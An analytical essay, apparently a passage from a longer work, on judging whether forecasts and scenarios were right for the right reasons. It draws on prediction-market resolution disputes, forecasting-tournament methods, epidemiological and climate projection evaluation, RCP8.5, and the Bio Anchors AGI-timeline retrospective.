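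Someone other than the writer of a question should settle it. According to Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, the answer should nearly always come from a third party's publication or from the site's administrators. AI scenarios don't always get this check. The AI Futures Project, for example, graded its own predictions for 2025. When an important question can't be settled without judgment, Metaculus appoints a *Resolution Council*, a named person or group with authority to decide.

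Metaculus resolves a question as *Ambiguous* when nobody can establish what happened. It *annuls* a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, often because events have made one of the writer's assumptions false. Forecasters get no score in either case.

Annulling a question can hide a forecaster's mistake about the cause. Suppose a question written in 2021 had assumed a Diplomacy breakthrough in 2025 and asked how many months later the first useful assistant would go on sale. The breakthrough came in 2022, so the administrators would probably annul the question. A forecaster who had firmly believed that Diplomacy would lead to useful assistants would then lose no points.

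### The letter and the spirit

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the text whenever it can, because two forecasters who read the same words should be answering the same question. The background section, where a scenario author's account of how the event will come about would naturally go, doesn't affect how the question resolves.

Common sense fills some gaps in a question's wording. If the question is whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, nobody counts the 1945 bombings. People are less willing to rely on common sense when money is at stake. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Two disputes on these markets from early 2026 show what happens when an event comes about in an unexpected way.

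On January 3, American special forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound in Caracas. Fortune (2026) reported that traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had put the chance of his capture by the end of January as low as 5.5%. Traders on Kalshi, a competitor, had put the chance that he would leave office before February at 7%.

When Polymarket's contract on Maduro leaving office paid out, a trader who had expected Maduro's own generals to remove him collected as much per contract as one who had expected an American raid. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that one user, whose account was a week old at the time of the raid, had made more than $400,000 on the contract. Many people suspected inside information. If they were right, this trader knew the mechanism but still received the same dollar per contract as the other winners.

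Polymarket also had contracts on whether the US would invade Venezuela. According to Struct, a site that tracks such markets, the January contract would pay if the US "commences a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela" by January 31. President Trump announced after the raid that the US would "run" the country, and people who had bet on an invasion thought they had won. Polymarket disagreed. Straight Arrow News' *What’s an invasion?* quotes its reply that Trump's remark didn't turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* reports that at least one trader held positions that would have been worth nearly half a million dollars.

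Polymarket's reading fits the text, because the rule was about control of territory and the soldiers took one man and left. But the rule also depended on what the attack was intended to achieve, and a clairvoyant who watched the whole raid still couldn't be sure of that. The contract's title made things worse, because many people would call 75 deaths and a captured president an invasion. Metaculus tells question writers that a title mustn't mislead readers about how the question might resolve.

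The other dispute concerned Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi offered a contract on whether he would leave office before March 1, and promoted it heavily on social media. American and Israeli strikes then killed him. Under the terms quoted by InGame, which covers the betting industry, Kalshi would settle the contract at "the last traded price (prior to the death)" if Khamenei "leaves solely because they have died".

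Under this rule, the payout depended on what other traders had believed just before Khamenei died. If the last price was 40 cents, someone who had bought Yes at 20 cents would get 40 cents instead of a dollar. Someone who had bought at 60 cents would also get 40, and would lose money even though Khamenei was out of office.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the rule in a statement: "We don't list markets directly tied to death" (WYSU, 2026). Kalshi refunded its fees, but many traders felt cheated. *Kalshi Is Sued Over 'Death Carveout' For Khamenei Trades* (Perera, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in a California federal court alleging that the company failed to disclose the exception properly.

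Kalshi included a mechanism in its criteria for moral and legal reasons, not to test whether traders understood Iran. Metaculus has a similar moral concern but handles it in the opposite way. Its guidelines forbid questions about when a particular person will die, and suggest asking instead when that person will "no longer serve on the court". A judge's death would therefore settle the question just as a resignation would. The regulator may take this choice away from American exchanges. According to the law firm Cahill, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has drawn up rules that would require contracts on a leader leaving office to exclude any unlawful removal.

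Polymarket, which operates offshore, had no special rule for death but still faced a dispute over Khamenei. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* says some Polymarket traders argued that the news reports hadn't reached the required consensus in time. Leaving the mechanism out of the settlement rules removes one source of dispute, but people can still disagree about the evidence.

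### Why most questions leave the mechanism out

Forecasting tournaments settle questions on outcomes because, in practice, outcomes are easier to check than causes. Metaculus normally rejects a question if settling it would take the staff more than about 15 minutes. Anyone could find out in that time that Maduro no longer ran Venezuela, but people still disagree about what the raid was for.

Secrecy makes mechanisms even harder to check. Suppose the question is whether a company used games to train its agent. If the company says it did, the answer is Yes, but if it says nothing, nobody can show that the answer is No, so the administrators would have to annul the question. Metaculus warns against such questions because they give forecasters a reason to predict Yes whatever they believe.

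Fixed criteria about the outcome also leave less room for excuses. Tetlock found that experts are good at explaining why their failed forecasts were nearly right. Such criteria protect forecasters as well, because a hostile grader could otherwise always find some detail of the mechanism that was wrong.

Tournaments give full marks to forecasts that come true by luck. They can tolerate this because they ask hundreds of questions, over which good and bad luck should roughly cancel. A scenario has only a few outcomes that matter, and luck on one of them can make the author's reputation. A scenario's predictions also tend to come true or fail together. If computing power grows quickly, a dozen predictions about AI may all come true for that one reason, and the author will seem to have been right a dozen times. Metaculus partly corrects for this in tournaments by giving less weight to questions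 that are highly correlated with others.

*Best practices for question writing*, Parallel Forecast's guide to questions about technology, lists "trivial pathways" and "spurious resolutions" among the ways a question can miss what its writer wanted to know. For example, someone who wants to measure progress in household robots might ask whether any company will sell one by 2028. That question would resolve as Yes if a firm sold three remote-controlled machines as a publicity stunt.

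### Questions that follow the path

A tournament can test how a scenario reaches its outcome by asking about the links between its events as well as the outcome itself. The simplest tool is the *conditional pair*, which on Metaculus joins two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters give the probability that the child resolves Yes if the parent resolves Yes, and again if the parent resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't happen and later scores the other like an ordinary question.

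The gap between the two probabilities shows how much the forecaster thinks the parent matters. Suppose someone said in 2021 that useful agents were 90% likely by 2026 if an AI mastered Diplomacy first, and 10% likely otherwise. Both the parent and the child happened, so the 90% forecast earns an excellent score. Metaculus would annul the 10% forecast, which contained the more striking claim that agents would probably not come without Diplomacy.

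A *question cluster* is a set of specific questions about one theme. Clusters make it harder to switch between looser and stricter readings after the event, because each reading can have its own question. However, Metaculus scores every question in a group separately, so the scores can still fail to show an error about how two events are linked.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has developed a more ambitious method, the *conditional tree*. Its researchers ask experts which earlier events would most change their probability of a distant outcome. They then arrange these events as branching points, and forecasters give a probability for each branch and for the outcome at its end.

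In a small tree with invented numbers, a forecaster in 2021 gives a 40% chance of useful agents by the end of 2026 and a 30% chance of an AI that plays Diplomacy well by the end of 2023. If the Diplomacy AI arrives on time, the forecaster would put the chance of useful agents at 75%, and if it doesn't, at 25%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40. The Diplomacy question is worth asking because the forecast will rise by 35 points if the answer is Yes and fall by 15 if it is No. A question about export controls that would move the forecast by only two points either way could be left out.

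Cicero appears in 2022, so the forecaster raises the forecast from 40% to 75%. When agents arrive, the Brier penalty is 0.06 instead of 0.36. The forecaster scores better because of a link that played no part in what happened.

Adding a level to the tree, with a question about the link between the Diplomacy player and agents, corrects this. Suppose the forecaster had also said that, once a Diplomacy player existed, there was a 70% chance that developers would build an assistant with its technique within two years. If they did, agents would be 90% likely, and if they didn't, 40%. These figures agree with the earlier one, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. By the end of 2024 no such assistant exists, and the forecast falls back to 40%, where it was in 2021. The forecaster gets credit for the general expectation that agents would come and none for Diplomacy.

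### The Diplomacy step as three questions

A tournament could have tested Kokotajlo's step from Diplomacy to useful assistants with the questions below.

| Question | Source for the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Player.* Before 2026, will a program built around a language model do at least as well as the average human opponent over 40 games of Diplomacy? | A published paper | Yes, in 2022 |
| *Timing.* If so, will a company start selling, within two years of that paper, an assistant that completes 80 out of 100 online errands, such as buying a USB stick? | An independent test; No if nobody has published one | No |
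| *Training.* When the first such assistant goes on sale, which tasks made up most of its reinforcement learning: games, code and mathematics, web errands, or something else? | A panel of three named researchers, who may interview people at the company | Not games; most likely code and mathematics |

The timing question tests whether Diplomacy was the trigger. It is conditional, so Metaculus would have annulled it if no Diplomacy player had appeared. The training question tests the mechanism directly.

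Someone who believed the story might have given 80% to Yes on the timing question, and 70% to games and 10% to code and mathematics on the training question. If timing resolved No and the panel chose code and mathematics, that person's log scores would be −1.61 and −2.30, or −3.91 in total. Another forecaster expected agents because of growing investment and computing power, but didn't favour any training route. With 30% on Yes for timing and 30% on code and mathematics, this person would score −0.36 and −1.20, or −1.56 in total. A single question about whether useful agents would exist by 2026 couldn't have distinguished the two forecasters.

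These questions have weaknesses. A scenario with the right mechanism would have failed the timing question if the transfer from games to assistants had been slow. Settling the training question depends on a company's willingness to talk and would take far longer than 15 minutes. That question is also easier to write now than it would have been in 2021, when the true answer might have fallen into the catch-all option. Still, even a rough version written in 2021 would have spared later graders the argument about whether web errands count as a kind of game.

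### Grading the reasons themselves

A grader could judge the forecaster's explanation instead of writing more questions. Tournaments often invite explanations, but competition discourages people from giving them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) found that eight of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One of the ten admitted to commenting less over time, especially when there was prize money, because it was better not to share.

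The IARPA tournament nevertheless left a large collection of written reasons. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used it to test whether a language model can tell good reasoning from bad. They listed 60 patterns, such as whether a forecaster uses statistics from similar past cases, oversimplifies, or shows extreme confidence. For nearly every pattern, they predicted in advance whether it would go with better or worse forecasts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored each explanation 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern.

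The sample contained 55,463 explanations, each with its forecast, on 368 yes-or-no questions. Half were no longer than 35 words. The researchers combined the marks into one quality score and compared it with accuracy. They measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it, and a forecaster's accuracy by averaging results over a whole season.

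The correlation between quality and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. Older methods of text analysis, which mostly rely on word counts and dictionaries, reached 0.06 and 0.39. The figure for single forecasts is low partly because a sensible forecast of 10% will still look bad one time in ten.

The score was much better at identifying poor explanations than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine groups by quality score, accuracy rose steeply across the lowest three groups and hardly at all after that. A probability that matched the explanation and attention to timing were among the strongest signs of an accurate forecaster. Oversimplifying and taking the *inside view*, or judging a case from its own details instead of from similar past cases, were signs of a less accurate one. This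 is a problem for scenario writers, because a step-by-step story about one future takes the inside view almost by definition.

People judged the tournament's explanations less well than the language model did. In the last season, other forecasters rated some of the explanations for usefulness on a five-point scale. Across the 5,190 explanations with enough ratings, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. Raters tended to prefer longer explanations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, but longer explanations didn't go with more accurate forecasts. In a separate, more recent dataset, human ratings did about as well as the model on single forecasts.

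The 60 patterns capture good reasoning habits, but none of them measures whether a mechanism was true. GPT-4o marked 77% of explanations as containing causal reasoning, without checking whether the cause operated. Karvetski and colleagues then tested the marks only against outcomes, so a clear, modest, well-sourced argument for the wrong cause counted as evidence that the marks work if the event happened anyway.

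Where a track record exists, it is also a better guide than the quality score. Forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the quality score. This supports the tournaments' practice of scoring only outcomes, since doing so over many questions identifies a lasting skill. Scoring the reasoning is most useful when an author has no track record, but a method tuned on 35-word comments may not work on a scenario of many thousands of words.

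### Naming the facts that matter

Another way to judge reasons is to ask forecasters which facts would change their minds. People who argue about AI call these facts *cruxes*. If forecasters can name their cruxes in advance, a grader can later check how those facts turned out. Conditional trees rely on experts being able to name their cruxes.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict cruxes, the factual questions on which two forecasts of the same event take different sides and which could change the conclusion. Before the results were known, the researchers had models forecast 15 events from Metaculus about 30 times each, and 59 games in an American college basketball tournament nine times each. They identified the cruxes by comparing the forecasts in pairs, and also asked a model to predict them before it saw any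 of the forecasts.

The model did poorly at predicting where the forecasts would disagree. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted disagreement over whether free throws would be decisive, but one point the forecasts differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For a question on whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, it predicted disagreement over the company's cash reserves, but the forecasts differed in how much weight they gave to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy.

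To measure the match, the researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They then shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random and counted again. The real overlap was smaller than the shuffled one. Shuffling sets a demanding standard, because it gives the overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool, but the result does show that the two lists were about systematically different things. Taking the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

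The comparison on the Metaculus events was a little unfair because the predicting model saw only the text of the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. The basketball games didn't have this problem, since the model read the same scouting reports that the forecasts were based on. However, most of the models were small, and the strongest models may predict their own behavior better.

The test measures a model's self-knowledge, and its cruxes may be unrelated to the true mechanism. Reber and colleagues define a crux as something on which a model's forecasts disagree, so an assumption shared by every forecast can't be a crux. If a model in 2021 had written 30 forecasts about AI agents that all assumed training on games, that assumption wouldn't have appeared among the cruxes, even though it was the one that most needed checking. Reber and colleagues also describe CruxBench, a benchmark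 that measures how far a prediction market moves when the answer to a proposed crux comes out. It is closer to a test of what matters in the world, or at least of what traders think matters. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits on CruxBench, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time at random.

### Testing a causal pathway

A direct test of a mechanism needs a claim about causes that could turn out false. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, give a formula for how well a chain of events explains something unlikely, such as a market crash or a technical failure. The user draws a diagram of which events influence which, chooses some of them as *root causes*, and computes

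pathway score = 1 − log P(all events on the path | do(root causes)) / log P(final event)

The word "do" means making the root causes happen from outside, as in an experiment. The score is close to 1 if that would make the whole path nearly certain, zero if the path would still be as unlikely as the final event was to begin with, and negative if the path would be even less likely. A negative score means the explanation is harder to believe than the event it explains, which can easily happen with a detailed story.

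Haghighat and Janzing work through a chain of four events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does. The first has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The second always follows the first, the third follows the second 1 time in 1,000, and the fourth follows the third 1 time in 100. The last event therefore has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If only the first event is a root cause, the rest of the chain has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the score is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, so an account that mentioned only the first event would leave out most of what was surprising about the chain. If the third event is also a root cause, only the 1-in-100 step is left unexplained, and the score rises to 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

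The "do" separates this method from conditional questions. In the tree above, the forecaster raised the probability of useful agents from 40% to 75% on seeing an AI that could play Diplomacy. Much of that rise could come from what the Diplomacy player revealed about the general pace of progress. If someone had simply handed every laboratory a finished Diplomacy player in 2021, the probability of agents might have gone up to only 42%. A simpler version of the score, which ignores the steps in between, gives Diplomacy 1 − log 0.42 / log 0.40 = 0.05 as an explanation of the agents. Someone who wrongly used the 75% would get 0.69. (A 40% event isn't rare, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.)

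The intermediate steps matter when several causes could each have produced the result. Suppose that either a model that plays Diplomacy or one trained on mathematics would have been enough to produce useful agents, and that both existed. The simpler score would be high for both. The pathway score also covers the events expected to link the cause to the result, so a grader can check whether they happened. For Diplomacy they didn't, because no laboratory built its assistants with Cicero's technique.

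This method comes closer to measuring whether a mechanism is true than marks for reasoning or lists of cruxes do, but it needs the diagram and the probabilities. An engineer with a faulty computer system can often get them from records of thousands of ordinary days, or by switching parts off. Nobody can rerun 2022 without Cicero, so for an AI scenario the 42% would be somebody's opinion, and a defender of the Diplomacy story could reasonably offer a higher figure.

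## Separating wrong assumptions from a wrong model

Epidemiologists also have to evaluate projections for conditions that never occurred. For example, they may project how many people will go to hospital if most of the population gets vaccinated, and then fewer people get vaccinated than they assumed. If the hospital figures don't match the projection, the cause may be the wrong assumption about vaccination, a misunderstanding of the disease, or both. Howerton and Lessler (2025) work out how to tell these errors apart in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*.

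### How two errors cancel

Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospitalizations for a season with high vaccine uptake. Uptake turns out lower, and hospitals admit 1,050 people. If only 700 people would have been admitted with high uptake, the projection was 300 too high for the season it described. The lower uptake added 350 admissions, which hid the error by bringing the total to only 5% above the projection.

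The *model error* is the part that would remain even if the scenario's conditions had been met, here 1,000 − 700 = +300. The *assumption error* is the part that arises because the world didn't meet those conditions, here 700 − 1,050 = −350. Together they make up the gap that everyone can see:

projection − observation = model error + assumption error

−50 = +300 − 350

These are *compensating errors*, which have opposite signs and leave the final figure close to the truth. Howerton and Lessler describe such a model as getting "the right answer, but for the wrong reason". They propose a *total error*, the sum of the two errors' absolute values. Here it is 300 + 350 = 650, thirteen times the visible gap of 50.

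Now suppose the same model also made a projection for low uptake, and actual uptake fell between the two.

| Scenario | Projected | Would have happened | Observed | Model error | Assumption error | Visible gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High uptake | 1,000 | 700 | 1,050 | +300 | −350 | −50 | 650 |
| Low uptake | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,050 | +100 | +150 | +250 | 250 |

On a chart, the high-uptake projection would look excellent and the low-uptake one poor, although the model represented the low-uptake season much better. An official who relied on the model would also have made a bad decision, because the two projections imply that a vaccination drive prevents 300 hospitalizations when it would have prevented 500. For this reason, Howerton and Lessler argue that model error matters most to people who use projections to choose between policies.

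The total error is a useful warning, but it counts error from wrong assumptions and error from a wrong model equally. A grader should also report the two separately, because a modeler who misjudges how many people will get vaccinated may still understand the disease.

### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe the 700. Howerton and Lessler compare three ways around this.

The simplest method is to grade only the scenarios whose assumptions came close to what happened and ignore the remaining difference. Someone has to decide how close is close enough. With a loose limit, errors in the assumptions still count against the model, and with a strict one there may be no scenarios left to grade. Even a good result doesn't show how the model would have done in the excluded scenarios.

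Another way is to estimate the missing observation from places where uptake differed. A researcher could plot hospitalizations against uptake for the 50 American states, fit a curve, and read off the figure for the uptake the scenario assumed. The estimate depends on having the right curve. Herd immunity, for example, can make hospitalizations fall faster than a simple curve would suggest. The researcher would also need to allow for other differences between the states. The method works better for a season's total than for weekly figures.

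The remaining option is to rerun the model with each state's actual uptake. The researcher compares the new projections with the observations, works out how the error varies with uptake, and then estimates the error at the uptake originally assumed. This last step is needed because two models can be equally accurate at the actual uptake but very different at other levels. But modelers already know the outcome when they rerun the model, and have an incentive to adjust it. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simple stand-in in advance that could supply the model's projection for any level of uptake.

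Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods in a simulation of 50 places, where they could calculate what would have happened under each scenario. The projections assumed that 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated, and actual uptake fell somewhere in between. Grading only the nearest scenario gave systematically biased results, because some bad projections looked nearly perfect and some nearly perfect ones looked bad. Rerunning the models recovered the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing observations did so in 10 of 20. Howerton and Lessler still prefer estimating the observations in most cases, partly because it doesn't rely on modelers to rerun their models honestly, as the simulation assumed they would.

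The simulated models were wrong about numbers, such as how fast the disease spreads, but had roughly the right structure. Howerton and Lessler acknowledge that no fundamental part of the process was missing. Their test therefore shows that these methods can find a wrong number in an otherwise sound model, but not how well they would find a wrong mechanism.

### Seventeen climate projections

Some climate projections are now old enough to grade. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared projections published from 1970 onwards with temperatures up to 2017. Their main analysis covers 17 projections, the latest from 2001. They left out one from 2007 because ten years of data were too few to judge it.

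A climate projection combines an assumption about *forcing* with a model of how the climate responds to it. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Future forcing depends largely on what people burn, and the model uses physics to estimate how much warming a given forcing produces.

Hausfather and colleagues first compared projected and observed warming directly. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they calculated for both the model and the real world:

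implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is in degrees per doubling. Suppose a model projected 1.0 degree of warming from 2.0 watts of forcing, but the world got 1.4 watts and warmed by 0.7 degrees. The projection was more than 40% too warm. But both the model and the world warmed by half a degree per watt, so the implied response is 1.85 degrees per doubling in each case. The model described the climate correctly, and the error in its projection came from the emissions used as input.

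Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on the direct comparison, and 14 were on the corrected one. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

The best-known model that looks better after the correction is the one James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario he called most plausible, Scenario B, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves the model about 21% too warm per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. A few percentage points of that excess may arise because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the oceans.

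Correcting the forcing moved five projections from inconsistent to consistent, but it also exposed an error in a 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell, which went from consistent to inconsistent. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Mitchell's scored 0.91 for temperature, the second-best of the 17, and 0.41 for the implied response, the second-worst.

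Mitchell's was one of four projections from the 1970s that got the temperature about right through compensating errors. The models were too sensitive because they treated the atmosphere as adjusting to new forcing at once, when the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming. But their forcing was somewhat low because it included only carbon dioxide. Wallace Broecker, who made one of the four projections, later published an article called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017).

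The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, so the rise from 10 to 14 doesn't mean that every projection improved. The correction raised some scores and lowered others, as it should if it distinguishes projections with good physics from those that were right by luck.

Dividing by the forcing is simpler than rerunning a decades-old model, but it assumes that warming stays roughly proportional to forcing. Hansen's Scenario C breaks this assumption because it held forcing roughly constant after 2000, while the model's oceans were still warming in response to earlier forcing. The implied response was too high, and the projection failed the corrected test, although the same model passed in Scenarios A and B. The correction is reliable only when the assumed conditions were fairly close to the real ones.

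Hausfather and colleagues excuse climate modelers for wrong emissions assumptions because emissions depend on human behavior, technology and economic growth. That is fair to a physicist who predicts what will happen if emissions follow a certain path, but less obviously fair to people who write AI scenarios, because they claim to forecast technology and economic growth.

### RCP8.5 and the 1% match

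The emissions assumptions that climate modelers use can themselves be right for the wrong reasons. RCP8.5 (Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5) is a very high emissions scenario that scientists published in 2011 as one of a set of four. The number is the forcing it reaches by 2100. It assumed no climate policy and a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that it represented roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. But many papers called it "business as usual", as though it were the likely result of doing nothing.

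The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, describes the dispute that followed. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading because coal use seemed to have peaked and current policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, rather than the roughly 5°C in RCP8.5. They worried that treating an extreme scenario as the norm would make people defeatist and exaggerate the cost of action.

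Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that RCP8.5's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the historical figure. They then extended the record using International Energy Agency projections, adding emissions from industry and land use. RCP8.5 was still the closest of the four scenarios in 2030, but by 2050 the extended record fell between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, a moderate-emissions scenario. They recommended RCP8.5 for planning because the agency's figures left out carbon that warming itself would release, for example from thawing soils.

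Hausfather and Peters answered that the match came from two errors that cancelled out. RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use, such as forest clearing. In an invented example, a scenario has 520 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and 60 from land use, while the true figures are 500 and 80. The totals match, but the errors for the two sources add up to 40 billion tonnes if the grader ignores their signs. Hausfather and Peters added that estimates of land-use emissions are very uncertain, and that Schwalm's group had assumed these emissions would rise, whereas the standard scenarios had them falling.

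Schwalm and colleagues replied that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is what matters, and that RCP8.5 was still the closest match to it. They also noted that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when projected.

Each side was right about a different use of the scenario. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a burned forest warms the planet as much as a tonne from coal. Eos' *The Debate over the United Nations' Energy Emissions Projections* points out that someone who studies physical climate risks may care more about total carbon in the atmosphere than about its source. The scenarios also differ little in warming until around mid-century. An engineer designing a flood barrier for 2035 could therefore have used RCP8.5 safely.

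The source of the emissions matters a great deal for later decades because the two errors could cancel only while they stayed about the same size. In RCP8.5, emissions from coal keep climbing for the rest of the century, and land use is too small a source to offset an error that large. Anyone who took the 1% match as evidence that the scenario was right about energy would have expected the match to last.

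McSweeney and colleagues report that yearly emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then flattened, and have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. A running total from 2005 is slow to show this change because it includes the years when emissions were close to the scenario. Hausfather co-wrote that article and so is not a neutral judge, but the emissions record is public.

In April 2026, the scientists who design scenarios for climate models published seven new ones, none equivalent to RCP8.5. They wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. The new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. Eos reports that this scenario assumes governments roll back clean-energy policy.

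President Trump said on social media that the United Nations' top climate committee, the IPCC, had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC didn't design or retire the old scenarios. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the new paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario and it was always meant like that". Chris Smith, a co-author, said the scenario wasn't implausible in 2010 but became so because the world had since lowered its emissions trajectory.

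The retirement of RCP8.5 is a judgment about its assumed emissions. Thousands of model runs used those emissions, and their estimates of how the climate would respond may still be correct. To check, a grader has to compare warming with forcing, as Hausfather and colleagues did for the older projections.

### Bio Anchors, a sound account with a wrong date

RCP8.5 got the total right but its parts wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report did nearly the opposite. It forecast when developers could afford to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work, and its central estimate was in the 2050s. Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the reasoning mostly held up but that the date looks about twenty years too late.

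Cotra's model has two main parts: how much computing it takes to train AGI, and how quickly developers get access to that much computing. For the first, she took a weighted average of several guesses, or anchors, based on biology. Some started from the human brain. Another was the total computation done by animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Training GPT-3, the largest AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations.

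For the second, she estimated the growth of *effective compute*, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as the computing used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If a developer uses twice as much computing and new algorithms make each operation three times as useful, effective compute grows sixfold.

The retrospective compares the growth Cotra expected with Epoch AI's estimates of actual growth. The expected figure for physical computing below is the total divided by the figure for algorithms.

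| Growth per year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. She left out the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the gap in the first row. Most of the total error came from her forecast of algorithmic progress.

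Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate for AGI because she expected slower progress there than on a narrow, well-defined task. Later research suggested that progress is faster on harder tasks, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for simple ones. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component of the model.

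A single wrong input can shift a forecast by a decade, because differences in yearly growth compound. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than GPT-3 had. If effective compute grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach that level in about 22 years. At 10.7-fold a year, they would reach it in just under 12. This is a simplified example, and Cotra's actual model is more complex.

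### What the rerun shows

In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's Bio Anchors model that allows for AI speeding up its own development. John Crox reran Davidson's version in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures and got a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches what many people in the field now expect, and treats Bio Anchors as largely successful apart from one bad number.

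The rerun does show that a forecaster can get an early date and still assume that progress comes through computing power. But it is weaker evidence than the climate test, because Crox changed more than the growth rates. Correcting those alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and he reached 2030 by also revising how much AI research existing systems could already automate. He made both changes knowing which answer would look sensible, which is the problem with reruns that Howerton and Lessler describe.

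Hausfather and colleagues also had thermometer readings to compare their results with, whereas Crox's 2030 can only be compared with other people's forecasts, some of which come from the same model. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, Kokotajlo has praised Cotra's model and reportedly based *AI 2027* on it, after replacing her anchors with his own estimate of the computing needed. If so, his agreement with the rerun isn't independent confirmation.

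The corrected input is in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of yearly gains from algorithms, all between about threefold and fourfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates yearly gains of between 16-fold and 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. Its estimate isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it counts improvements made after a model's main training and measures how little compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. But if 16-fold had been the right input since 2020, the simplified calculation would give a date around 2027. With 60-fold, the calculation would have AGI arriving in 2025, and a grader would have to conclude that the model was wrong as well. How much of the error a grader attributes to the assumptions therefore depends on how algorithmic progress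 is measured.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the model was at fault all along, mainly because of its anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the reply calls it absurd that their nervous systems should affect a forecast about AI. The retrospective defends the model by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the result. But if the errors cancel out, that shows only that the bad anchors did little harm to the average, and gives no reason to trust the method that produced them.

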